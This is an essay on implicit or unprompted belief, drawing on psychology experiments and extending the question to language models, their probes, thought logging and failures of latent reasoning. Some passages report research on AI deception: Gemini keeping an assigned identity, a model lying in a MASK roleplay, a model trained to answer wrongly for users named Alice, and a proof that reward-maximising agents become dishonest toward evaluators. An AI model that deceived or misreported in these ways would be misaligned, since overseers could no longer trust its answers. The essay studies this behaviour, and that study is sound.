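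Judging something plausible is also different from believing it. A reader might find it plausible that the heir is overweight but have no opinion about whether he is. This is a reason to require, on the core-belief view, that a person's core beliefs imply p rather than just make it likely. But the requirement may be too strict for everyday cases. The homebody's belief that there is a church in Nice is based on what French cities are usually like, and no stored fact about France strictly implies it.

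### Untaught comparisons that are faster than taught ones

George Potts found a more striking exception to the rule that inference takes time. In experiments published in 1972 and 1974, people read a passage that ranked several animals or people on a quality such as intelligence. The passage compared only neighbours in the ranking. For six animals, it might say that A is smarter than B, B than C, and so on down to F. The participants then answered questions about these pairs and the others.

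Potts found that people were generally faster and more accurate on pairs that were further apart in the order, even though they had never read a sentence comparing those pairs. If they had stored the five sentences and chained them together when asked, "B is smarter than E" should have taken longer than "B is smarter than C", because it needs three of the sentences. It should also have produced more errors, because forgetting any one of the three would break the chain.

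They may have merely noticed which animals came at the ends. Anyone who remembers that A is the smartest can answer every question about A. With four animals, this would explain performance on all the untaught pairs, because A and C, B and D, and A and D each include an animal from one end. Six animals give a better test, because three of the ten untaught pairs (B and D, B and E, and C and E) include neither end. Longer series still produce an advantage for distant pairs, although questions about the ends are especially easy.

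The usual explanation is that people combine the sentences into a single mental ordering, something like a row of positions. Positions that are farther apart are easier to distinguish, so people compare B with E faster than B with C. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer had found the same pattern in 1967 when they asked people which of two digits was larger. People answered faster for 2 and 9 than for 8 and 9, and two-digit numbers show a similar effect.

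In the planets case, the woman should be quicker to judge that 8 is less than 27 than that 8 is less than 9, although "there are fewer than nine planets" seems the more obvious consequence of there being eight. She may therefore be slowest on the consequences closest to what she has stored, so an experimenter could not rank her implicit beliefs by their distance from her core simply by timing her. This doesn't refute Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, whose prediction compares a stored answer with an inferred one.

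People who have learned the series confirm that B is smarter than E faster than they confirm a comparison they were told, but this doesn't show that they already believed B is smarter than E. Their mental ordering might contain only the position of each animal, with no separate record of each comparison, in which case they would still have to compare two positions when asked. By the definition of explicit belief, "B is smarter than E" would then be implicit. So might "B is smarter than C", even though they read exactly that sentence, because people may not remember a sentence in the form in which they read it.

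Another explanation doesn't require an ordering. When animals such as squirrel monkeys and pigeons learn a series by trial and error, with a reward for choosing A over B, B over C and so on, they often choose B over D when they first meet that pair. They could do this because each item has acquired a value, with items near the rewarded end worth slightly more. A larger difference in value would make the choice easier. Human participants who read a passage can also say that B is smarter than E and explain why, which is harder to explain by values alone.

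Potts's results could help the core-belief view more than the other three, provided that it drops the idea that core beliefs are separate sentences and allows that people can read consequences off an ordering, as they might off a map. It can then explain how five sentences can give someone fifteen beliefs. The results are harder for Audi to explain. Reading off a position is not retrieving a proposition that the person believed earlier, so on his view a reader has only a disposition to believe that B is smarter than E. It is then odd that she reaches this new belief more easily than the ones she formed while reading. The results fit dispositionalism, because her dispositions concerning B and E were at least as strong as those concerning B and C, whatever she had stored.

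### When separate facts come together

The host who served satay to his guest never connected her allergy with the peanuts in the sauce. Neuroscientists disagree about when people make such connections. People may connect two facts while learning the later one, so that the connection is already in memory before anyone asks, or they may do so only in response to a question, with the facts staying separate until then.

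In "Integrating Memories in the Human Brain" (2008), Daphna Shohamy and Anthony Wagner argued that people can link related memories during learning. Participants in a brain scanner learned by trial and error which scenes went with which faces. Two of the faces went with the same scene, and one of these faces also went with a second scene. Later the participants had to say which scene the other face went with. They had not been taught to pair it with the second scene, but doing so is a natural generalisation. People who made this generalisation had shown related changes in activity in the midbrain and the hippocampus, which is essential for new memories of events, during learning. Shohamy and Wagner concluded that an event can bring an overlapping earlier event back to mind, so that people store the two in a linked form.

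Dagmar Zeithamova, April Dominick and Alison Preston reported more direct evidence in 2012. People studied pairs of pictures, and some later pairs repeated a picture from an earlier one, such as B with C after A with B. Patterns of brain activity while they studied B with C indicated how strongly they were reactivating their memory of A. The stronger the signs of reactivation, the better they did afterwards at connecting A with C.

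Dharshan Kumaran and James McClelland showed in 2012, using a computer model, that successful inference does not require a link between A and C to be stored before the question. In their model, the hippocampus keeps each pair as a separate memory. When a question mentions A, it activates the memory of A with B, which activates B, then the memory of B with C, and then C. Activity keeps circulating between the items and the memories of pairs, so several memories can influence the answer together. The model reproduces people's ability to connect A with C and to judge untaught pairs in a series.

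Both processes are possible, so the question is when people use each. In 2017, Alexis Carpenter and Daniel Schacter found evidence that answering a question can itself join memories. Their participants saw scenes that shared an object, such as a man with a toy in a room with a white couch and a boy with the same toy in a room with a brown couch. Participants who correctly inferred that the man and the boy were connected were more likely to mix up details of the two scenes, for example by remembering the wrong couch, but only if they had answered the question about the connection before being tested on the details. When the details were tested first, correct inference was not associated with extra mistakes. If people had merged the scenes while studying them, the extra mistakes should have appeared in either order.

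Being asked a question had the kind of lasting effect that would support Audi's view, but this does not show that all inference works the same way. The participants had seen many arbitrary scenes and had little reason to look for connections between them.

People can also connect facts when they are neither learning nor answering. Helen Barron and colleagues (2020) taught people and mice that one cue went with another, and later that the second cue went with a reward. When the mice had to infer that the first cue would lead to the reward, hippocampal cells that responded to the second cue also became active, much as Kumaran and McClelland's account would suggest. While the mice rested, cells for the first cue and cells for the reward also fired together, although the mice had never experienced one with the other. So an animal may at first connect two facts only when it needs to, and then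 form a direct link between them during rest.

One new fact can also rearrange much of what a person already knows. In a 2023 study by Stephanie Nelli and colleagues, people learned two separate rankings of six unfamiliar objects each, on an invented quality called "brispiness". They then learned how one object from the first ranking compared with one from the second. This was enough to settle the order of all 36 pairs with one object from each ranking, and many participants judged the other 35 correctly after very little training. Brain scans from before and after suggested that the two rankings had become one long line, so it seems unlikely that participants did this by storing 35 new sentences.

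If people link separate facts during learning or rest, the core-belief view is right that they were already in a relevant state before the question, though that state may be less specific than a belief. A linked memory of two faces and two scenes is not obviously a record that this face goes with that scene. If people link the facts only when asked, they had no such record beforehand, which counts against anyone who claims that they had stored that content. Core-belief theorists do not claim this about implicit beliefs, so they can accept the finding as long as the inference is easy. Dispositionalists can accept it too, provided the person was already disposed to act and feel accordingly. In most of these experiments, participants probably were not, since someone who has never connected the man with the boy would not be surprised to learn that they are strangers.

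### What readers infer without a question

Researchers can use reading experiments to study inferences that people make without being asked. Susan Haviland and Herbert Clark (1974) timed people reading pairs of sentences. People took longer to read "The beer was warm" after "Mary got some picnic supplies out of the car" than after a sentence in which she got out some beer. The delay suggests that readers had to infer that the picnic supplies included beer before they could make sense of the second sentence.

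The readers probably had not formed that belief before they reached the second sentence. They could have guessed that there might be drinks, but the text had given them no reason to settle on beer. The second sentence gave them that reason, and they drew the inference without being asked because they needed it to understand the text. This supports Audi's claim that people can form such beliefs without deliberately considering them.

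Readers are less likely to draw inferences they do not need. In 1986, Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff gave people a sentence about an actress who falls from the 14th storey while a film crew is getting ready to shoot. Anyone asked what happened to her would say that she died. McKoon and Ratcliff instead showed people single words and asked whether each had been in the text. If readers had already concluded that she was dead, the word "dead" should have seemed familiar and been hard to reject. People had some trouble rejecting it, but mainly when a word from the sentence came just before it as a reminder. McKoon and Ratcliff concluded that readers had stored only something vague, such as that something bad had happened.

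The case of the actress falls between those of the planets and the red books. Her death is an obvious consequence of what the reader knows, and he would be astonished if she walked into the next scene unharmed. On a dispositional view, he comes close to believing that she is dead as soon as he finishes the sentence. The experiment suggests that he has not stored this, but it does not show that he lacks the dispositions. It also suggests that people often fail to draw obvious consequences even while paying attention to the facts that support them. If readers have not drawn such a consequence a second after reading a dramatic sentence, it is hard to suppose that people work out the consequences of the number of planets in advance.

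### Answers about a law that did not exist

George Bishop and colleagues studied people who, unlike those in the experiments above, had no good grounds for their answers. In a survey of the Cincinnati area, described in "Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs" (1980), interviewers said that some people wanted to repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act and asked respondents whether they agreed. The act did not exist, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether respondents had an opinion on the matter, the share who gave one fell to about a tenth or less.

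These respondents cannot have had a stored belief about whether to repeal the act, and they may not have formed one when asked. The fall in the number of answers suggests that many people answered only because the question seemed to require it, and their choice of answer may have been arbitrary.

Other respondents probably worked out an answer when asked. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked Americans about real but very obscure bills at about the same time, argued that people guess what a bill is about from its name and then apply the opinions they already have. Someone who distrusts the government might want to repeal anything called a Public Affairs Act. When *The Washington Post* asked about the act again in 1995, more than 40% of people gave an opinion. Telling people that President Clinton, or instead the Republicans in Congress, wanted to repeal it also shifted their answers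 in line with the party they supported.

On this interpretation, the answers follow from something the respondents had stored, but only together with a guess that the question prompted. A core-belief theorist can therefore deny that respondents implicitly believed the act should be repealed. Audi can deny it too, since they lacked sufficient grounds until they heard the act's name and interpreted it. Dispositionalists can point out that nobody had been planning to write to Congress about the act, or would have been disappointed to hear that it was still in force. Even by a loose standard, it would be misleading to say that a respondent "already believed" it should be repealed.

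The woman's answer about the planets is much more stable. She would give it even if the interviewer let her say she had no opinion, and she wouldn't change her mind if told that a politician thought there were more than 27. Such stability is better evidence of an earlier belief than a quick reply is, though her answer could also be stable because her grounds for it are.

### Defending an answer one did not give

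Research on choice blindness suggests that people can also be wrong about opinions they have just expressed. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the one they found more attractive. Each person did this fifteen times, and was sometimes asked to explain the choice while holding the photograph. In three of the trials where they were asked to explain, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of these switches at the time, and at most 26% were detected even when counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some explained their supposed choice by mentioning features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

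People may have no firm opinions about attractiveness, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tested moral questions instead. In their study, 160 people filled in a survey of twelve statements on a clipboard that secretly replaced two of the statements with their opposites. A person who had agreed that something was wrong now seemed to have agreed that it was permissible. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. In a later study of political attitudes, some effects of such false feedback lasted at least a week.

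Failing to notice a change does not show that these people had no real opinion to begin with and produced one for the survey and another for the experimenter, as a sceptic could say. They may have trusted the form more than their memory of ticking it, or preferred not to seem inconsistent in front of a stranger. The experiments also provide no evidence about the many people who did notice. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite the moral survey as part of the evidence that people can have contradictory beliefs. On that interpretation, a person who argues for both sides has records supporting each, and the clipboard affects which of them she uses.

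Both interpretations allow that explaining an answer can change what a person thinks, and older research supports this. In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum describe a study by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper in which students took a pill of powdered milk, supposedly for research on memory. The students then wrote essays in favour of banning controversial speakers from campus, a policy that most of them opposed. Those who felt they had written the essay by choice were more likely to support a ban afterwards. However, students who had been told that the pill would make them tense changed their minds no more often than those who had been instructed to write. They could attribute their discomfort to the pill, so they had no need to justify what they had written. This result would be hard to explain if writing the essay had only revealed a belief the students already held.

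In the cases that matter for implicit belief, such as the woman and the 27 planets, the person has no view for a question to reverse. But the question might produce a belief merely by stating a proposition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dispute about this between what it calls Cartesian and Spinozan theories. On a Cartesian theory, a person who encounters a proposition can accept it, reject it or suspend judgment. On a Spinozan theory, which Mandelbaum has defended, the person automatically believes it at first, and rejecting it takes further effort and attention.

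If the Spinozan theory is right, the woman believes that there are fewer than 27 planets as soon as she understands the sentence, and she would have believed it briefly even if it had been false. We could then learn almost nothing from her immediate "yes" about what she believed the day before. We could learn more about what she already knew from how easily she rejected the claim that there are more than 27.

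## What it means to attribute an unprompted belief to a language model

Researchers can run a language model twice from the same starting point, once with a question and once without, and read every number inside it each time. With a person, nobody can go back to see what she would have done without the question. But a language model does nothing until it receives some text, so every observation of it follows a prompt of some kind.

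A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each word into a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers, partly by passing information from earlier words to later ones. It then uses the final list for "in" to compute a probability for each possible next word, and "Louisiana" should get a high one. To write a longer text, the model adds a likely word to the prompt and repeats the process.

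Some critics think that a language model cannot believe anything, because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with the way the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and in the process humans came to track the truth about many things. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. This shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have none.

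### Beliefs in the weights and judgments in the activations

According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), a neural network's dispositional attitudes would be in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations. For example, a model's standing belief that Paris is the capital of France would be in the weights, and the activations would contain a judgment about Paris only while the model was processing something related to Paris.

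The distinction between stored beliefs and beliefs in use corresponds only roughly to the distinction between a model's weights and its activations. If a user mentions early in a long conversation that her sister is allergic to peanuts, the weights do not change. The information is in the activations for that part of the text, even while the model is helping with a tax form and not using it. The weights also contain the model's general abilities, such as comparing numbers, so finding that an answer comes from the weights does not show whether the model had stored the answer or worked it out.

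Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would take a full description of an AI system's computations and list its attitudes over time. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgment held with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Such a log would matter for safety because a list of active concepts might not distinguish a system that believes a war has begun from one that wants to start a war, since the concept of war could be active in both.

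A complete log may be impossible, however. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A model that believes there are eight planets would believe that there are eight planets or Paris is in Peru, and so on without end. He suggests three ways to keep the log finite:

- record only occurrent attitudes, such as active judgments;
- record only the most significant attitudes on some scale;
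- search for attitudes that meet a chosen criterion, and record those.

Recording only occurrent attitudes would leave out every unprompted belief, including those a safety team might most want to know about, such as a standing belief that nobody checks the model's work at weekends. The other two methods could include such beliefs, but whoever runs the search still has to decide what counts as already having a belief.

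One objection to Chalmers's account is that it ignores how much computation it takes to turn a dispositional attitude into an occurrent one. Suppose one network can look up "p or q" directly, while another can look up only p and uses a general circuit to work out statements with "or". Chalmers's log would contain the same entry for both. Yet if someone removed p from each network, the first might still affirm "p or q" and the second would not. Chalmers could log only the attitudes that the system can activate with at most c units of computation. But choosing c raises the same difficulty as choosing how many steps of derivation a person's implicit beliefs may take. It is also unclear what the log would then add to a description of the circuits. Chalmers's general answer is that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals can give reasons and capture generalisations that an account of the algorithm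 misses. This is a good defence of logging some attitudes, but it does not require treating the two networks alike.

### One answer, four verdicts

Suppose someone asks a model whether the solar system has fewer than 3,862 planets, and it answers yes. Its developers search the training text and find thousands of passages that give the number as eight, but none that compares it with 3,862. The model therefore did not simply repeat an answer from that text.

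On the core-belief view, the model already believed this if it had stored that there are eight planets and could easily derive the rest. Both conditions are hard to apply. Many facts share the same weights, so there may be no separate record of each one, although Chalmers describes experiments that trace "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" largely to certain middle layers of one model. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, one could count a derivation as easy if the model can do it in a single pass through them, without writing down intermediate steps. This limit is less arbitrary than a limit on the number of logical steps. But it would imply that a larger model that produces 408 in one pass already believed that 17 × 24 = 408, while a smaller one that has to write out 340 + 68 did not.

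On Audi's view, the model had at most a disposition to believe that there are fewer than 3,862 planets, and formed the belief as it processed the question. Unlike the woman who answers on Monday and remembers on Tuesday, the model loses the belief when the conversation ends. Each new conversation starts from the same weights, so unless the developers train the model further or let it keep notes, it is the same on Tuesday as it was on Sunday, before the question. The distinction between retrieving and forming a belief is also less clear for the model, because it computes even "eight" from its weights each time. Audi's defenders would need to explain why computing "eight" counts as retrieving a belief while computing "fewer than 3,862" counts as forming one.

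A dispositionalist would ask what else the model is disposed to do, such as whether it flags the number when proofreading an article that mentions "the 5,000 planets of our solar system". Systems that act over longer periods offer better evidence. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record observations and plans in ordinary sentences. In a simulated town, one such agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

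Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a language agent's belief that p is a sentence with that content in its memory file. That would be an explicit belief, but the agent could also have implicit ones. Suppose its file includes the fact that the party starts at five, but not whether that is after lunch. If the agent schedules the shopping for after lunch without anyone raising the question, it is relying on the party starting after lunch. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that Stalnaker's and Marcus's theories allow language agents to have beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's theory, the dispositions that make up belief include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so language agents would be borderline believers at most if they are not conscious.

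An interpretationist would attribute the belief about 3,862 planets if doing so helped to predict the model's behaviour. But several attributions may predict it equally well, and *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, concludes that there may therefore be no unique thought log to recover. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, argues that anyone can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences, so interpreters need a standard of what a rational agent ought to believe. That standard has to allow for the model's limits, as it does for a person's.

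We can loosely say that the model already knew there were fewer than 3,862 planets, since a user would have no reason to tell it that in a prompt. Chalmers suggests speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, to avoid debates about whether AI systems have minds. This makes it easier to attribute something like belief to a model, but leaves open whether the model has such an attitude to everything it could easily work out.

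### Why a prompt is not a neutral test

A prompt can change what a model takes itself to be, whereas a question may give a person a new belief but rarely changes who she thinks she is. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about what it was. Gemini might instead have been following instructions, but they reject this explanation because telling the model to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. That is some evidence that the belief changed, though a model might also obey "You are Qwen" more strictly than an instruction to pretend.

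Other prompts seem to produce only a performance. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The agent knows of an incident that could be blamed on power cuts, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that everything was secure. This reply would count as dishonest under MASK. Yet when researchers told models to stop roleplaying and describe themselves, the models almost always dropped the characters they had been assigned in MASK.

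Smith and colleagues also asked models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use. Most models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Since a yes-or-no question might itself suggest that something was wrong, the researchers separately asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author. For MASK prompts, it often answered that the author was an AI researcher.

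This still doesn't show that Gemini believed the White House scene was fictional before anyone asked, a question Smith and colleagues raise and leave open. On the core-belief view, Gemini already believed this if it had registered enough clues and the conclusion was easy to draw, while on Audi's view it may have formed the belief only when asked. The best evidence for an earlier belief is the novelistic description, which Gemini produced before anyone mentioned realism. But like sitting down without testing the chair, the description might come from something like habit, because a model that has learned from many novels might continue a dramatic scene with such details.

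Unlike psychologists, researchers studying a language model can ask one copy a question and give another copy a task where the answer matters, so the question cannot affect how the second copy does the task. But the second copy also needs a prompt, which may set a role or supply part of the answer. When a model's answer to a question varies with the wording, Chalmers suggests treating it as one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

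### What calling an answer a lie presupposes

Whether a model is lying or strategically deceiving someone depends on what it believes. A model that gives an outdated answer because its training ended too early is mistaken, not lying, because to lie it must state something it believes to be false. Strategic deception, as Smith and colleagues define it, also requires a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

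Researchers often try to establish whether a model lies by asking it a plain question and then pressuring it to answer differently. Suppose a model first answers that there are fewer than 3,862 planets. In a second conversation, it plays an astronomer whose funding depends on there being thousands, and it answers that there are more. Calling the second answer a lie assumes that the belief from the first conversation was also present in the second.

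On the core-belief view, this is a reasonable assumption, since the weights are the same in both conversations. If Audi is right, the plain question may have produced the belief, and the second prompt may have kept it from forming. The second answer would still conflict with the model's stored belief that there are eight planets. But people aren't lying when they say something that conflicts with their beliefs without noticing, much as the host served satay without connecting it with his guest's allergy. A lie requires a belief at the time of speaking, so Audi can call the answer a lie if the model formed the belief while processing the second prompt. A dispositionalist would look at the rest of the second conversation. If the "astronomer" still planned a tour of the whole solar system with eight stops, the model probably believed all along that there were only eight planets.

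A model may reliably give false answers without having any relevant belief. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. Smith and colleagues compare the opossum to a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model might know that its answers are wrong, it might have learned in training that different answers are right for Alice, or it might just be responding to the name.

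With people and animals, we can often settle such questions by comparing words with actions. A man who says that a chair is safe but won't sit on it probably doesn't believe it. When a model only produces text and two of its outputs contradict each other, neither is better evidence of what it believes. We have better evidence when a model can act, for example if it reports that a file is unimportant but makes three backups before deleting it. However, inferring beliefs from actions requires some idea of what the agent wants. Smith and colleagues point out that we know roughly what drives animals, such as food and safety, but we are much less certain about the drives of language models, if they have any.

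### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Economists can give people a reason to report their beliefs accurately. Suppose a person announces a probability x for some event, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If she thinks its probability is q, her expected payment is q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)(1 − x²), which is highest when x = q, so if she wants the money she should report what she thinks. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot receive the payment and may not care about money. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output.

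They give four standards that such a representation should meet, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it should generally mark true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts on related sentences should fit together.
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output.

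Researchers often look for such representations with a probe, a separate program that uses some of the model's activations, but not the prompt, to predict whether a sentence is true. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations. Chalmers describes a test of this kind on a network trained to play the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activations that represented a black piece on a certain square to represent a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

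*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards to language models. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. These results are good evidence that models have something belief-like when they process a sentence. They are weaker evidence about unprompted belief, because a probe can detect whether the model represents a sentence as true only after the model has been given that sentence.

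Of the four standards, coherence bears most directly on implicit belief. If a model marked "there are eight planets" as true but "there are fewer than 3,862 planets" as false, it would be hard to argue that in believing the first it also believed the second.

### The limits of training a model to report its beliefs

Developers could instead try to train a model to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things they cannot check. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish honesty from truthfulness. A football referee who relies on accurate but fallible linesmen will sometimes make an honest call that is false. In their definition, an agent A that observes o gives an honest answer y to a question about a variable Y if and only if y is its own best guess:

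P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible answer y′.

Rewarding true answers may encourage honesty, since an agent that wants the reward should give its best guess, but developers can reward only what they judge to be true. If an engineer marks a model's reports on whether pieces of code are correct, a model that reports its best guess and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict will get the same marks as long as the engineer is right. They will differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

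Friedl and colleagues prove two results about whether training produces honest agents, under some technical assumptions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that reliably earns the highest reward will be dishonest, because it will give the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a dishonest agent. The second result applies to any training method that does not favour one fully capable agent over another. It does not show that dishonesty is likely, and a method that also examined the model's activations might avoid the problem. Such a method would need a trustworthy way to read beliefs from activations, which Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are meant to help researchers find.

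Their definition of honesty also treats implicit beliefs as beliefs the agent already has. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, and they assume that agents make the best possible use of their models. Such an agent has a best guess about every variable in its model, even if no one has asked about it and however long the guess would take to calculate. This simplification is harmless for the proofs, but it brings back a form of logical omniscience. Suppose a real system has stored a company's accounts and the whole tax code, but has never worked out what the company owes. If it gives the wrong figure, it may be hiding what it believes, or it may not yet have a belief about the amount.

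## Experiments on what language models infer from what they were taught

Testing whether a system has inferred a consequence of what it stores requires knowing what it stores and whether it was ever given the consequence directly. This is hard to find out about people. The woman in the planets case may have read as a child that there are far fewer than 27 planets, and then forgotten reading it. With a language model, researchers can invent a fact, train the model on it, and ask about a consequence that no text has stated. They can also compare the model with a copy that was not trained on the fact, and inspect or alter the model's activations while it answers.

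A model can correctly state a consequence of what it was taught in three ways. Training may have stored the consequence in the weights as a separate association, which the model only has to look up. The model may compute the consequence from other facts in a single pass through its layers. Or it may succeed only if it first writes out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Researchers can test whether a model needs written steps by forbidding them, but it is much harder to tell whether the model looked up the consequence or computed it in a single pass.

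### Facts that work in one direction

If the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, then Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. This is barely an inference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up facts of this kind and fine-tuned several existing models on them, which means training the models a little further. In one set of 30 facts the description always came before the name, and in another the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

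When the largest version of GPT-3 was taught facts with the description first, it produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts taught with the name first, its accuracy was 50% in the taught order and 0% in the reverse order, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set. Adding other facts in both orders, which could have taught it that such sentences are reversible, did not help. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the failure isn't a general inability to treat the two sentences as equivalent.

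Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, but when asked about those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him when asked who her son is. This evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. However, older Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

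These models are several generations old, but a newer model shows the same effect. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Google's Gemma 3 4B, with ordinary training to predict the next word, still scored near 0% on reversals. It did better when they hid parts of each sentence and trained it to restore them. On invented celebrities, Gemma then reached 45%, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads sentences in both directions, reached 86.4%. But if the training never hid the entity that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell back to 0%. The improvement therefore seems to come from practice at predicting that entity rather than from a new ability to reverse facts.

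The researchers then compared the activations for 20 facts with those for their reversals. The activations for a fact and its reversal were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference between them from the difference between the fact and certain other facts. This suggests that the model stores a fact and its reversal separately. But the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so the two could still be linked in a more complicated way.

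Other researchers have tried to fix the reversal curse by changing the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, which greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also reports that exposure to both orders largely removes the gap, and attributes the gap to word order in training rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that suitable regularisation of the training data is enough. If so, the curse results from a common way of training language models and is not inherent to them.

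The original GPT-3 result is awkward to describe in terms of belief. "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "*Abyssal Melodies* was composed by Uriah Hawthorne" express the same proposition on most accounts, so the model cannot believe one and not the other. A representationalist can say that the model has a record that only one kind of cue retrieves. Similarly, many people have to run through a few letters of the alphabet to say which one comes before Q. A dispositionalist can call the model's state an in-between case of belief.

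The test is also harder than the question about 27 planets, because the model has to produce a name rather than judge whether a given proposition is true. So these results don't show that GPT-3 would have rejected the reversed sentence or been unable to recognise it as true.

### Combining two facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models could draw a conclusion that needs two premises. They taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born. They used 693 such trios of names. For 450 of them, the training included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test used the other 243.

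Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the combined questions if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models that could be checked assigned the correct city no higher probability than a random one. Forcing a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help, nor did training it to represent the linking person (here Hay) partway through.

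Models did have some success without written steps when both facts were in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when one came from their original training. In the last case, researchers taught Llama 3 8B only that an invented person had, say, Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly. If it had combined the facts whenever it could recall both, it should have answered about 64% correctly. This is good evidence that a model can combine facts within a single pass but often fails to do so.

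Balesni and colleagues suspect that the linking entity has to play two roles. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, but finding Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an eight-layer network trained from scratch on invented symbols. The network learned every individual fact and some combinations. It could then answer new combinations whose second fact came from the group used in the training combinations, but no others, however long it was trained.

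The network had computed the linking entity by the fifth layer. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations for this entity with those for the same entity in a different fact. Late enough in training, the network usually still gave the right answer, whereas random noise in the same place made its answers wrong. So the later layers were using the linking entity in the successful cases. The entity was also present in the failures, but there the later layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into an output, not to start a second search. When Zhang and colleagues sent the activations through the same layers a second time, the network could answer every kind of combination.

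In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 on English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the training text never combined facts about two people. In one condition, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about this group, but only 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding any of nine kinds of text about other people never raised accuracy on the combined questions above 2%. For those other people, the best mixture of texts gave 76%. The added texts had combined facts about them, so the model may have learned particular associations rather than a general method, as Karmim and colleagues suggest.

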